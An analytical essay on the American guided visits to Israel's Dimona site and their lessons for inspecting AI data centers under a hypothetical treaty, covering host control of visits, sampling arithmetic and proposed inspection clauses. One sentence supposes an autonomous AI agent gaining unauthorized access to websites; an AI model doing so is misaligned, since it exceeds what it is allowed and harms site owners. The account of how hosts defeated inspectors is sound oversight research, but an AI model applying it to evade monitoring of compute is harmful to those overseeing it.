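# Lessons from the Dimona visits for announced inspections of AI data centers

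## The Dimona visits and the inspection of AI data centers

Israel made the plutonium for its first nuclear weapons at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near the town of Dimona in southern Israel. Between 1961 and 1969, teams of American scientists toured the site to find out whether it had a military purpose, and they repeatedly reported no weapons work. During those years, Israel built a large underground plant there to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and ran it from about 1966.

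Researchers have proposed international limits on AI, but a state is unlikely to keep to a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping to it too. Visits to data centers could help it check, because advanced AI depends on many thousands of specialized chips, housed in large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Competent people visited Dimona repeatedly and still came away with a false picture, because the host (the state and the operator of the site being visited) had prepared what they would see. A host could try the same at a data center, and the Dimona record gives some idea of which safeguards would make that harder.

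### Dimona in outline

Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, describe the Dimona project as a secret within a secret. The outer secret was a 1957 agreement under which France helped Israel build a nuclear reactor. American officials discovered the reactor in late 1960, and that December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that it was for research. The inner secret, which very few people in France or Israel knew, was a six-story underground plant for separating plutonium.

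The plant mattered because a state with a reactor cannot use the plutonium it produces in a bomb until that plutonium has been separated from the fuel. As a reactor runs, some of the uranium atoms in its fuel capture neutrons and, after a few days of radioactive decay, become plutonium. The plutonium makes up a small fraction of the used fuel and is mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, an operator has to dissolve the fuel behind heavy shielding and remove the plutonium chemically, a step called separation or reprocessing. A state without a separation plant would need somebody else to do this.

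Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) says Israel got the plant through a separate transaction with the French company Saint-Gobain, not through the official deal with the French government. Saint-Gobain kept working after President Charles de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960. According to French sources, the plant was completed around 1965 and produced its first plutonium in 1966.

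President Kennedy pressed Israel for regular access to Dimona, but the United States got a series of guided visits, mostly a day long, on agreed dates and with Israeli escorts. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of American nuclear work, supplied the teams. One team's account survives in the commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966).

| Visit | What the team reported | The project at that time |
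|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | No direct weapons-related activity | Reactor under construction |
| 1962 | The same | Reactor still under construction |
| January 1964 | All significant facilities seen; research the present intention | Most of the visible complex finished or nearly so; separation plant still incomplete |
| 30 January 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Separation plant complete around this year |
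| April 1966 | No chemical reprocessing capability on the site | Plutonium production starting this year |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant in existence or under construction | First nuclear devices about a month away |

Visits continued until 1969. Sources disagree about the total, though the difference does not affect the comparison with AI data centers. Cohen and Burr count eight, seven of them after Israel accepted regular visits in 1963, while Jewish Virtual Library reports nine teams. Those seven plus the visits of 1961 and 1962 make nine, so the lower figure probably leaves out one of the early visits.

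The clean findings at Dimona resulted from a wrong assumption about the site rather than from carelessness. The 1966 team allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and it recorded that the Israelis might have deceived it, though it thought this unlikely. But American analysts assumed that Dimona had no separation plant, although a report of December 1960 had named one and later estimates treated the matter as open. They thought that building one would take a new political decision and then about two years of work, and they were fairly confident that they would notice. The visit of January 1964, the first to a nearly finished site, was meant to serve as the baseline. Because the plant had been in the design from the beginning, that baseline was wrong, and later teams that found no change reinforced the error.

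Officials made the same assumption when they considered the gaps between visits. In October 1964 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol asked to put off the next visit until after the Israeli election of November 1965, which would have left the site unseen for about two years. The State Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that if Israel ran the reactor for plutonium from January 1964 to January 1966, it could produce 6 to 12 kilograms, enough for up to two test devices. They concluded that Israel could use the interval to build the separation plant they thought it lacked, but Israel was already finishing that plant.

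Kennedy and then President Johnson also wanted to use the findings to assure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful, hoping to hold back an arms race. Eshkol resisted and agreed only in June 1964. It is not known whether Johnson ever sent Nasser the message. If he did, a mistaken report would also have misled Egypt, which had no way to check it independently.

About a month after the 1967 team ruled out a reprocessing plant, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices using plutonium from Dimona. Public confirmation of the plant came only in October 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described it to the London *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy program from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed that the complex had been a weapons project from its conception. According to Cohen and Burr, it is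 still an open question when the United States government learned the truth.

### What an AI data center contains

Accelerators do most of the computing in an AI data center. They are chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-center GPUs. A server holds several accelerators alongside ordinary processors and memory. Servers slide into racks, which are metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person, and the racks stand in rows in large rooms called halls. Fast network links connect the racks so thousands of accelerators can work together on one problem.

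Electricity comes from the grid or from on-site generators and passes through transformers and backup batteries to the racks. The power used by the computing equipment is called IT power, and cooling and other building loads are additional. Almost all the IT power becomes heat, which air or, in densely packed racks, liquid carries to equipment outside the halls. The power going in and the heat coming out therefore give some indication of how much computing is possible inside, provided no one has falsified the figures.

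The chips' workload is what they are computing at a given moment. In a training run, a large group of chips works in step for days or months to produce a model, constantly exchanging results. When the chips serve users, smaller groups answer separate requests, and the load tends to rise and fall with demand. A person walking down the aisle sees much the same racks and hears much the same fans in both cases.

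An invented facility makes the quantities easier to hold on to. It has 100,000 accelerators in about 1,400 racks, or roughly 71 to a rack. Counting its share of servers and network, each accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts. The IT power is then

100,000 × 1.5 kW = 150,000 kW = 150 megawatts,

and a single rack takes about 107 kilowatts. A tenth of the facility is 10,000 accelerators, some 140 racks and 15 megawatts.

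The size of a training run is usually given as the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. If each accelerator sustains 10^15 operations a second, a round figure that is about right for current chips, the whole facility performs 10^20 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^24 a day. It then finishes a run of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, and a tenth of the facility finishes the same run in about four months. Either would fit between two annual visits and leave time to clean up afterwards, whereas the plutonium calculation of 1964 depended on a gap of two years.

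### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could cap the number of accelerators a state or company holds. It could also cap the size of training runs, require permission for runs above some size, or restrict how the chips are used. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives examples without endorsing them. One would require developers to stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Another would require an independent safety auditor to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance, possibly identified by the amount of computing they use.

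Inspectors' work differs a great deal depending on whether a rule covers the number of accelerators, the size of training runs, or the use of the computation. Inspectors with enough time and access can count accelerators. They can't determine the size of a past training run by looking at a hall on the day of a visit, because it depends on how many chips worked together and for how long. A rule about use is harder still to check, because it depends on the content of the computation, which a host has commercial and military reasons to keep secret. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares this problem to inspecting for chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of GPUs can train medical models and cyberweapons, so AI inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance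 is present.

The comparison with Dimona fits least well for forbidden training runs. The separation plant was one large, distinctive installation, and a single look at it would have overturned the American conclusion. A forbidden training run needs no such installation, because it can use the same racks that do permitted work the rest of the year. Baker also notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and give off radiation. Accelerators have no comparable signature. Dimona has a close physical counterpart only under a cap on chips, where a hall of unreported accelerators would correspond to the underground plant.

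### Correctness and completeness

Checking compliance with any limit would normally start from a declaration, in which the host states what it has, where it is and what it is for. Nuclear inspectors distinguish a declaration's correctness, meaning that what it lists is true, from its completeness, meaning that it omits nothing it should list.

A declaration for the invented facility might list 100,000 accelerators, their racks and the work they do. Inspectors who may choose racks freely can test whether the count is correct with fairly little work. If 5 percent of the 1,400 racks (70 of them) differ from their description, the chance that a random sample of n racks includes at least one of the 70 is about 1 − 0.95^n. For 60 racks, which take about a day to inspect, that chance is roughly 95 percent. But because the sample is drawn from the list, even a large one can't reveal a rack that the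 host left off. To find such a rack, inspectors need some reason to look behind a particular wall, in another building or in another part of the country.

The 1966 visit to Dimona shows the difference between verifying what is declared and finding what is not. The team drew up a balance of the uranium on the site, accounting for 40.98 tonnes against 40.96 tonnes recorded as received, partly by counting pieces and partly from the books. It also picked buildings at random and got into every one it asked for. Neither check could reveal a plant that was not on any list of buildings. The balance also left out the 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina, about twice the declared stock. Everyone at Dimona said they knew nothing about it. The team noticed this gap, warned that the uranium could pass through the reactor undetected between visits, and asked American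 intelligence to watch the entire country for other sites. Its first reservation was therefore about places it had not visited, although the unlisted plant was at Dimona itself.

The Israeli account was incomplete, and parts of it were incorrect. Dimona's director told the 1965 team that used fuel would probably go back to France. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel never sent any back and reprocessed the reactor core every six months.

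Israel was not alone in exploiting the gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, worked for decades under agreements that concentrated on declared facilities. Baker records that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of it. Governments then strengthened the rules considerably. The present system leans on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites, and Baker knows of no major failure where its strongest version applies. (The failures before that were serious but not final: other states discovered the programs in question, or their owners gave them up, before they yielded a weapon.)

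### Agreements and pledges at the end of 2026

No international agreement appears to give any state or agency the right to inspect an AI data center, and people who design such inspections still write about a treaty as hypothetical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working from a research event in April 2026, ask what inspections such a treaty would need if it existed, setting aside whether it is politically achievable.

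The most prominent talks between governments are between the United States and China. In late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. As InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out, the White House text did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for incident notification rather than comprehensive governance. One thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country.

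The agenda grew in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global regulation of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no way for either country to check the other, and says the presidents will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

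An incident channel, if it works, carries what a government decides to report. In inspection terms, it is a limited sort of declaration, and nobody is entitled to check whether it is correct or complete.

The AI companies have let outsiders further in. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and assess the risks of its models, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR staff have desks at the company and access to its internal tools, but customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and model architecture are generally off limits. METR may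 publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it finds them excessive.

OpenAI's arrangement, set out on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms are tighter, and some resemble those of the Dimona visits. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the team and chooses the staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments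 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily set up the program with credible partners, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. He also reproduces a term that the Dimona teams never had. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, however, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

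Checking an international agreement would involve counting accelerators and looking for unlisted halls, but the evaluators in these programs study models and safety practices instead. They are present because a company agreed to have them. A foreign government learns only what they publish, and Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it considers too sensitive to make public. An evaluator with access to training records may well know more about a company's workloads than any visitor to its halls could, but no agreement yet provides for using that knowledge to assure another state.

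### Proposals for on-site inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their proposal for a new international AI organization on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 percent of cases, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The proposed organization would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on power grids, semiconductor exports and patterns in the use of cloud services. It would conduct on-site inspections after an anomaly in the data or a request from a member state, and would also make routine visits to the largest facilities.

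Unlike past treaties, the proposal would let anomalies in computing activity automatically trigger a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site. Under those treaties, a state had to make an accusation first, and states tended not to when the suspect had a powerful patron. The automatic trigger would remove the need for one government to accuse another. Much would depend on keeping the monitoring data out of the host's reach, because a host that controlled the data could control whether an inspection was triggered.

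In the approach Baker described in 2023, mechanisms built into AI chips would help show whether a training run had followed the rules, and inspectors would visit data centers mainly to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of these inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. At the time, the methods for checking chips without exposing a host's secrets still needed development.

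Baker also advises starting with a limited system and closing its gaps when there is political will to do so, arguing that every one of the strongest nuclear arrangements grew out of a weaker one. Dimona is a difficult case for that advice because the visits there were also a limited first system, but they did not grow into anything stronger. The last visit took place in 1969, the year President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that accommodated Israel's undeclared nuclear status.

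## How a guided visit differs from an inspection

A guided visit differs from an inspection in who decides how the day goes. The two can look the same from the outside, because in both, experts walk through buildings, ask questions and write a report. On a guided visit, the host agrees to a date and then chooses the route, the people the visitors meet and the records they see. Inspectors have written rights to enter, measure, copy records and question staff, and the host can't withdraw those rights on the day.

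Israel allowed only guided visits at Dimona. According to JTA's *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons*, a 1966 news agency report, the tours were officially "visits" because Israel refused to let any foreign power inspect the reactor. American officials had wanted more. In talks with the British in 1962, they agreed that IAEA controls should be the objective, but they doubted that pressure on Israel would work. In the meantime, they thought "interim ad hoc inspections" were necessary, in words quoted by the Wilson Center.

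When Kennedy demanded regular access in 1963, Eshkol took seven weeks to agree, reluctantly, according to the National Security Archive. In his reply, Kennedy (1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*) thanked him for "generously agreeing to invite our scientists", conceding that the Americans would come as guests. He also asked that they come while workers were loading the reactor's core, before radiation built up inside. The team arrived in mid-January 1964 and learned at dinner, the night before its visit to the site, that the reactor had started on 26 December.

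### What the hosts controlled

Inspectors on these visits lacked time more than anything else. The three-man U.S. inspection team (1964) spent more than eleven hours at Dimona on a Saturday. They kept going after dark and used flashlights to look at one building that had no electricity yet. Late in the day the site's director, Manes Pratt, made clear they could not continue on Sunday. They left without entering about ten warehouses and garages, the medical center, the laundry and the service building, and probably missed a good part of the building for making reactor fuel.

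In 1965 a team of three asked to begin its visit to Dimona on Friday afternoon but got only Saturday. The visit lasted about 10½ hours, according to the team's report, which Brown (1965) of the Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress. The team gained an hour and a half by arriving at 7:30 instead of 9:00, and another hour by cutting lunch to thirty minutes. It lost time in the laboratories, where staff had prepared long talks about their research. The visitors had to interrupt these talks, "sometimes rather rudely", because the hosts had discouraged them from staying into the evening.

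The hosts also drew up the route. Their 1965 schedule left out the plant that made uranium metal and the plant that made it into fuel because, they said, one was partly shut down and the other was idle. The team asked to see both and was allowed to. But it saw only three of the four rooms equipped for plutonium work, and the room it missed had equipment for turning plutonium compounds into metal, the form needed for a bomb. No visiting team had yet seen the workshops.

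The Israeli hosts refused almost nothing. The 1964 team wrote that the hosts had shown it every facility it asked for and had not tried to interfere, and both teams praised Israeli cordiality. When visitors have one day to see a site with some twenty kinds of building, a host can keep them from seeing parts of it without refusing any request, by letting time run out.

The hosts' control over people began with the choice of day. *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (1961) reports that the two visitors came on a holiday, when the only people on the site were security guards and the staff who had come in to talk to them. They met the director and seven colleagues. In 1965, the escort officer, Moshe Gilboa, told the team that Friday afternoon would be difficult because too many of the site's approximately 1,300 employees would still be at work. The physicist Igal Talmi, who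 represented Eshkol, added that a Friday visit would mean telling many more people what it was for.

Escorts outnumbered the visitors in 1964. The group walking through the buildings usually had eight members, three of them American, and two or three more scientists joined it at each stop. The U.S. team thought a lone inspector would fare much worse, because the escort party would stay the same size and he would have little freedom to question anyone independently, whereas three inspectors could at least put the same question to different people without seeming rude. The hosts' control also extended beyond the site. They told the 1964 team to ask about Dimona only at Dimona, and the scientists it met elsewhere did not know why it had come. In 1965 a caller warned Talmi that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was staying at the team's hotel, and Talmi seemed relieved that none of the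 visitors knew him.

Under the 1961 rules, the hosts would answer every question but hand over nothing in writing and allow no photographs. In 1964 Pratt refused the team a copy of the site map, but when one of the Americans copied it by hand in front of everyone, an Israeli official only laughed and pointed out that north on the map was slightly off. In 1965 the team could check the site's uranium log and spot-check its master list of radioactive materials, whose column headings were in Hebrew, but the hosts took two members' cameras and put them in the trunk of the car.

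The clearest limit on questions concerned uranium from abroad. The hosts defined the visit as covering what was on the site, but not where the material came from. In 1964 Pratt told the team that the source of 20 tons of uranium concentrate was classified. A year later a team member mentioned a trade-journal item about a further order of about 80 tons. Pratt and Talmi both said they knew nothing about it, and Talmi promised to find somebody who did. At lunch he reported that the head of the U.S. desk at the Foreign Ministry had ruled the matter "outside the scope" of the visit and suggested diplomatic channels. The team took the question to the American embassy, where the ambassador decided to wait for instructions from Washington.

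### Were the visits always on a Saturday?

According to the reports, the 1961, 1964 and 1965 visits to Dimona took place on Saturdays, the Jewish Sabbath. The historian Avner Cohen has cited State Department documents in which Israel insisted on Saturday only for the 1969 visit. The weekdays of the other visits are less certain. Edwin Kintner, a nuclear engineer who took part in at least two of the later visits, denied that his were on Saturdays and remembered the site in full operation, with people at work in the laboratories.

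The hosts therefore defended the practice of holding visits on Saturdays, though they may not have kept to it every time. Saturday visits kept most of the workforce away from the visitors and unaware that foreigners were checking the site. The 1964 team recognized the second advantage, noting that sending several teams at once would make it hard for the hosts to conceal "from their own personnel" that an inspection was taking place.

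### The terms Washington asked for

For the 1965 visit the State Department tried to get something closer to an inspection. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*, set out what it told Ambassador Walworth Barbour to demand:

- at least two days on the site;
- "full access" to the reactor and the other facilities, with their operating records;
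- independent measurements, as needed to verify what the reactor had produced since the previous visit;
- the means to verify where any plutonium from the reactor was and what it was being used for.

Each demand would have moved a decision from the hosts to the visitors. With two days, the visitors could have compared notes overnight and returned to a building. Taking their own measurements would have made them less dependent on the hosts' figures, and accounting for the reactor's plutonium would have required Israel to show where it had gone.

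Eshkol rejected the terms outright. He told Barbour that they would put the visit on a new basis, make it look like an inspection and prejudice Israeli sovereignty. He said the team must be "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors.'" He would not agree to two full days, and he wanted the visit to follow the unwritten pattern of earlier ones.

Neither Washington nor any lower-ranking official pressed him. After the visit, Barbour was prepared to ask for more time at Dimona if the team thought it essential to see additional buildings, but was otherwise inclined not to pursue the matter. The team members did not think it essential, and agreed that, despite the haste, they had a satisfactory basis for judging the site.

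*Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* (Read, 1965), a two-page State Department memorandum to the White House, listed reasons to distrust the team's clean finding. Israel had hidden the reactor for about two years. Its officials had not allowed enough time for a thorough inspection and had ruled out questions about foreign uranium. Israel was also buying missiles from France that could carry nuclear warheads. The memorandum urged talks on putting all Israeli nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but it also concluded that, given the team's findings, the next visit could wait until after Israel's November election.

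### A former inspector's doubts

In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner* (1994), Cohen and Miller told Kintner that a separation plant had been operating under Dimona when he was there. He did not believe it, saying, "Now I don't think I'm quite that dumb."

He said that if Israel had separated plutonium at Dimona, it was "a miracle". He recalled that the director drove the team wherever it wanted to go and sent for the key when a warehouse was locked. One evening at dusk, he and a colleague, George Pleat, climbed fifty or sixty feet down into a tank area with flashlights and a Geiger counter. They found a little radioactivity, but he judged that it was not the kind left by separating plutonium. He argued that a separation plant needs heavy shielding, many tanks, chemical stores and shafts to the surface, and the CIA had shown the team years of overhead photographs with no sign of these.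 He accepted that Israel could make plutonium, and his team had estimated from the glow of the used fuel in its storage pool that there was enough for one or two weapons. He thought the separation might have happened somewhere else.

Kintner misremembered some details that can be checked against documents. He believed his two visits were the first, though teams had been going since 1961. He also recalled the chemist Floyd Culler being on both visits, but State Department records show that Culler was not on the 1969 team. So Kintner's account can't overturn what the 1964 and 1965 teams wrote within weeks of their visits. The accounts don't have to conflict, though, because he was on neither of those teams and the hosts may have loosened the rules later.

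Kintner's account is more worrying for anyone designing inspections if he remembered the free movement correctly than if he was simply confused. It would mean that he had a cooperative director, free access to the buildings and his own Geiger counter, and still missed a plant that was already running. The counter gave a true reading of the tank he took it to, but he could not use it to check tanks he did not know existed.

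One of Kintner's recollections is hard to reconcile with a working separation plant at Dimona. On his second visit, the Israelis showed the team a film of trucks carrying used fuel in heavy casks to a port, for shipment to France. The team asked the CIA whether it knew of such a ship unloading in France, and the CIA said it did. Once Israel had its own plant, it had little need to ship fuel abroad. Perhaps Kintner misremembered, or some fuel did go to France, or the CIA confirmed a voyage without knowing what was in the casks. Kintner acknowledged that the film could have been fictitious.

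### Which parts of the deception are documented

Accounts of Dimona often mix claims that rest on very different evidence. The restrictions on the visits are the best documented, because the visitors wrote them down at the time. The existence of the underground plant is also well established, because Vanunu's photographs and Perrin's confirmation are independent of each other.

There is also documentary evidence that Israeli leaders meant to hide the plant from the visitors. In September 1963, while the plant was under construction, Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues how much he feared that visiting American scientists would discover it. Cohen and Burr published the document in 2020.

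According to the visit reports, the hosts in 1961 openly described plans for a small pilot separation plant that could handle one kilogram of used fuel a day. At that rate, processing the reactor's 8.35-tonne core would have taken almost 23 years. In January 1964, four months after Eshkol's remarks, they told the team that they had postponed the pilot plant indefinitely. That may have been true, and some of the people who said it may have believed it, since very few Israelis knew about the large separation plant. But their answer left the visitors with a false belief about separation, and at least the prime minister knew it was false.

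The most dramatic details have weaker support. In his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, the journalist Seymour Hersh, citing unnamed Israelis, described a fake control room whose instruments misrepresented the reactor's operation. He also wrote that workers routinely bricked over a bank of elevators leading to the underground plant before foreign visitors came. As support, he said Culler had noted freshly plastered and painted walls in his official reports. The 1965 report, which Culler co-wrote, contains no such remark. Culler led the teams from 1966 to 1968, so the remark could be in a later report, but Kintner, who remembered writing a report with him, did not recall it.

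Cohen and Miller told Kintner that they too had information about a simulated control room, from French, Israeli and American sources. They named none of them, so a reader cannot tell whether they were independent of Hersh's sources. The stories may well be true, since they fit the effort that Israel evidently put into the project, and a plant under a building that visitors entered must have had its entrance hidden somehow. But a safeguard designer shouldn't rely much on the details. The documents alone show that the deception needed neither a fake control room nor false walls to defeat a one-day tour with a fixed guest list.

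### Why the visits failed

The first explanation Cohen and Burr give is that American intelligence never learned what France had agreed to supply. Their other explanations concern the terms of the visits, the visitors' judgment and the priorities of the government that sent them.

The terms were plainly weak. Whether better ones would have exposed the plant is harder to say, and Cohen and Burr themselves pull in two directions. They think that the State Department's terms might have given the United States a fighting chance, and they also call the failure "practically unavoidable". A little arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on the year. By the time of the 1965 visit the reactor had produced, according to the hosts, about 1,639 megawatt-days of heat. The team estimated that 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium a year was possible at 26 megawatts with the reactor running 85 percent of the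 time. A year of that is

26 × 0.85 × 365 ≈ 8,070 megawatt-days,

or roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. The reactor would then have made about 1.7 kilograms so far, too little for a bomb on the estimates of the time, and nearly all of it was still inside the reactor. If the hosts' figures were right, even a perfect account of the plutonium would have balanced in January 1965, with the separation plant complete or nearly so a short walk away. The same account in 1967, after the plant had begun to process fuel, could have come up short.

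Full access for two days might have worked better in 1965. The 1964 team, which had the most experience of the site, advised at least two days for the next visit. But it warned that even then, nobody should assume that three visitors "without police powers" could detect "skillfully concealed facilities".

The visitors too easily believed what Israel told them about the purpose of the site. Israel presented Dimona as an interim step toward nuclear power stations, and every team through 1965 accepted this. Cohen and Burr ask why a small country with few resources, which had just opened one research reactor and had no approved plan for nuclear power, would build a second, larger one as practice. Some Americans did question Israel's explanation. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) describes Robert Webber, the embassy's science attaché, as one of the rare exceptions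 in a government that misjudged the program. He insisted that the inspectors were wrong to discount Dimona's military potential.

The same visitors were quite tough about quantities. In 1964 two of them cross-examined the engineer in charge of the uranium metal plant about how much uranium Israel had produced domestically. His first answer implied some 15 tons, which agitated Pratt so much that he joined in the questioning, and the engineer lowered his figure to about 3 tons. The team recorded that it could not verify the hosts' figure for the uranium then in process. The 1965 team warned that Israel could fit a small separation plant inside an existing building. But the visitors, like the analysts in Washington, assumed that none existed yet, and no one had given them the means to check.

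The remaining explanation is political, and it has the firmest support for 1965. The United States wrote down proper terms, asked for them and dropped them when Eshkol objected. It had considerable leverage over Israel but chose not to use it, because Johnson and his advisers weighed nonproliferation against other political, diplomatic and security interests. Whether Johnson ever considered a confrontation is unknown. Marvin Miller, one of Kintner's interviewers, went further and described "a gentleman's agreement" not to push Israel too hard. He offered no document as evidence, and Kintner found it odd that a president would negotiate for inspections while his own agencies kept information from the inspectors. The weak terms can be explained without such an agreement, since a government that would rather avoid a quarrel will tend to accept them, and a clean report from its own experts then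 gives it a reason to stop worrying.

### What the visits were still good for

The visits were of some use. Eshkol's fear in 1963 shows that he thought discovery was possible even on a short tour, and his fight over a second day suggests that he thought extra time would increase the risk. The visits also forced Israel to keep a large workforce's story consistent from year to year. They may have slowed the project as well, since the plant was finished after some delays, though no source connects these to the visitors.

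The teams also established the reactor's design and likely output, and they listed what the next team should examine. In 1965 the list included any sign that the reactor was running on a schedule suited to weapons-grade plutonium. Even the refusal to discuss foreign uranium was informative, because the memorandum to the White House cited it as a reason for doubt. A plausible false answer might not have raised that doubt.

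However, the clean findings in the 1965 report led the State Department to conclude that it could wait longer for the next visit, at about the time the separation plant was nearing completion. Without a visit, the department would have had suspicions and no findings to weigh against them. The visits were probably worth having because they produced technical facts and inconvenienced the host, but they were harmful when used as evidence that no weapons program existed, which was Washington's main reason for wanting them.

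### Clauses for a data center

An agreement on data centers can include a clause for each thing the hosts controlled at Dimona. The clauses below are inferred from the Dimona record and are not based on any existing treaty. They include managed access, which lets a host shield secrets during an inspection if it answers the inspectors' question another way.

| Controlled by the host at Dimona | What inspectors may do at a data center | What the host may still protect |
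|---|---|---|
| Duration | Stay until they finish the list of rooms and racks they chose at the start, over several days if necessary | Safety rules and reasonable working hours |
| Route | Enter any room or building inside the boundary, and return to one they have already seen | Screens and labels that reveal a chip's or model's design |
| People | Pick whom to question from a full staff list, including night-shift technicians and contractors, out of the escorts' hearing | Agreed technical secrets, which staff may decline to discuss |
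| Records | Choose which records to see, read the originals and take copies | Agreed categories, such as customer data |
| Questions | Ask about anything on an agreed list, including where the accelerators came from and where any others are | A listed secret, if the host refuses in writing and offers another way to answer |

The first two clauses affect the chance of catching a false description. Suppose 5 percent of the racks in the invented facility are misdescribed. Inspectors who check 60 racks at random in a full day have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If briefings and a long lunch use up half the day, they check 30, and the chance drops to about 79 percent. If the host picks the route, the sample isn't random, and the host can reduce the chance to zero.

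The clause on people needs some adapting for data centers. A data center runs through the weekend, whereas the machines at a research site might be idle on a Saturday. But Saturday visitors to a data center would find only a small crew, perhaps with nobody who had moved racks or rewired a hall in the past month. The right to call in absent staff therefore matters more at a data center than the day of the visit.

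The U.S. inspection team also recommended that, if Israel reluctantly accepted a more intrusive visit, the senior American official involved in the negotiations should attend the opening meeting and state "the precise terms of the agreement" to both sides. This advice applies directly to AI data center inspections. It was sensible because the two governments had different understandings of how often visits would take place. Johnson wrote to Eshkol as though Israel had agreed to one every six months, which it never had.

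Good terms were not enough in 1965, because Washington drafted them and then gave them up at the first objection. An agreement can make such a retreat harder by fixing the consequence of a refusal in advance. If a host refused a listed right, the inspectors would have to report that part of its declaration as unverified, whatever else they had seen, and the other parties could suspend a matching obligation until the host relented. The visiting government would then have to deliberately excuse a refusal, whereas at Dimona it could let one pass by doing nothing.

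## Closed-off halls and equipment set out for a visit

The plutonium separation plant at Dimona occupied six floors below ground. American teams walked around above it on several visits, looking carefully at what they could reach. The 1966 team inspected buildings it picked at random, as well as the room the hosts had once intended for the pilot separation plant. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report, the room was about 20 feet by 40, with a ceiling of perhaps 18 feet, and held air filters and other supplies. The team judged it too small for any significant hot cells, the shielded chambers where intensely radioactive material is handled by remote control.

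The team was right about that room. It also sensibly looked for things a separation plant cannot do without. It found no laboratory with enough shielding to support such a plant. The waste evaporator stood behind only 18 inches of concrete, too little for the waste that separation produces, and the hosts said they had never used the three buried waste tanks. But a complete plant could still have been underneath if it had its own laboratory and handled its own waste. The team had good evidence that the visible buildings could not support a separation plant, but it concluded that the whole site had none.

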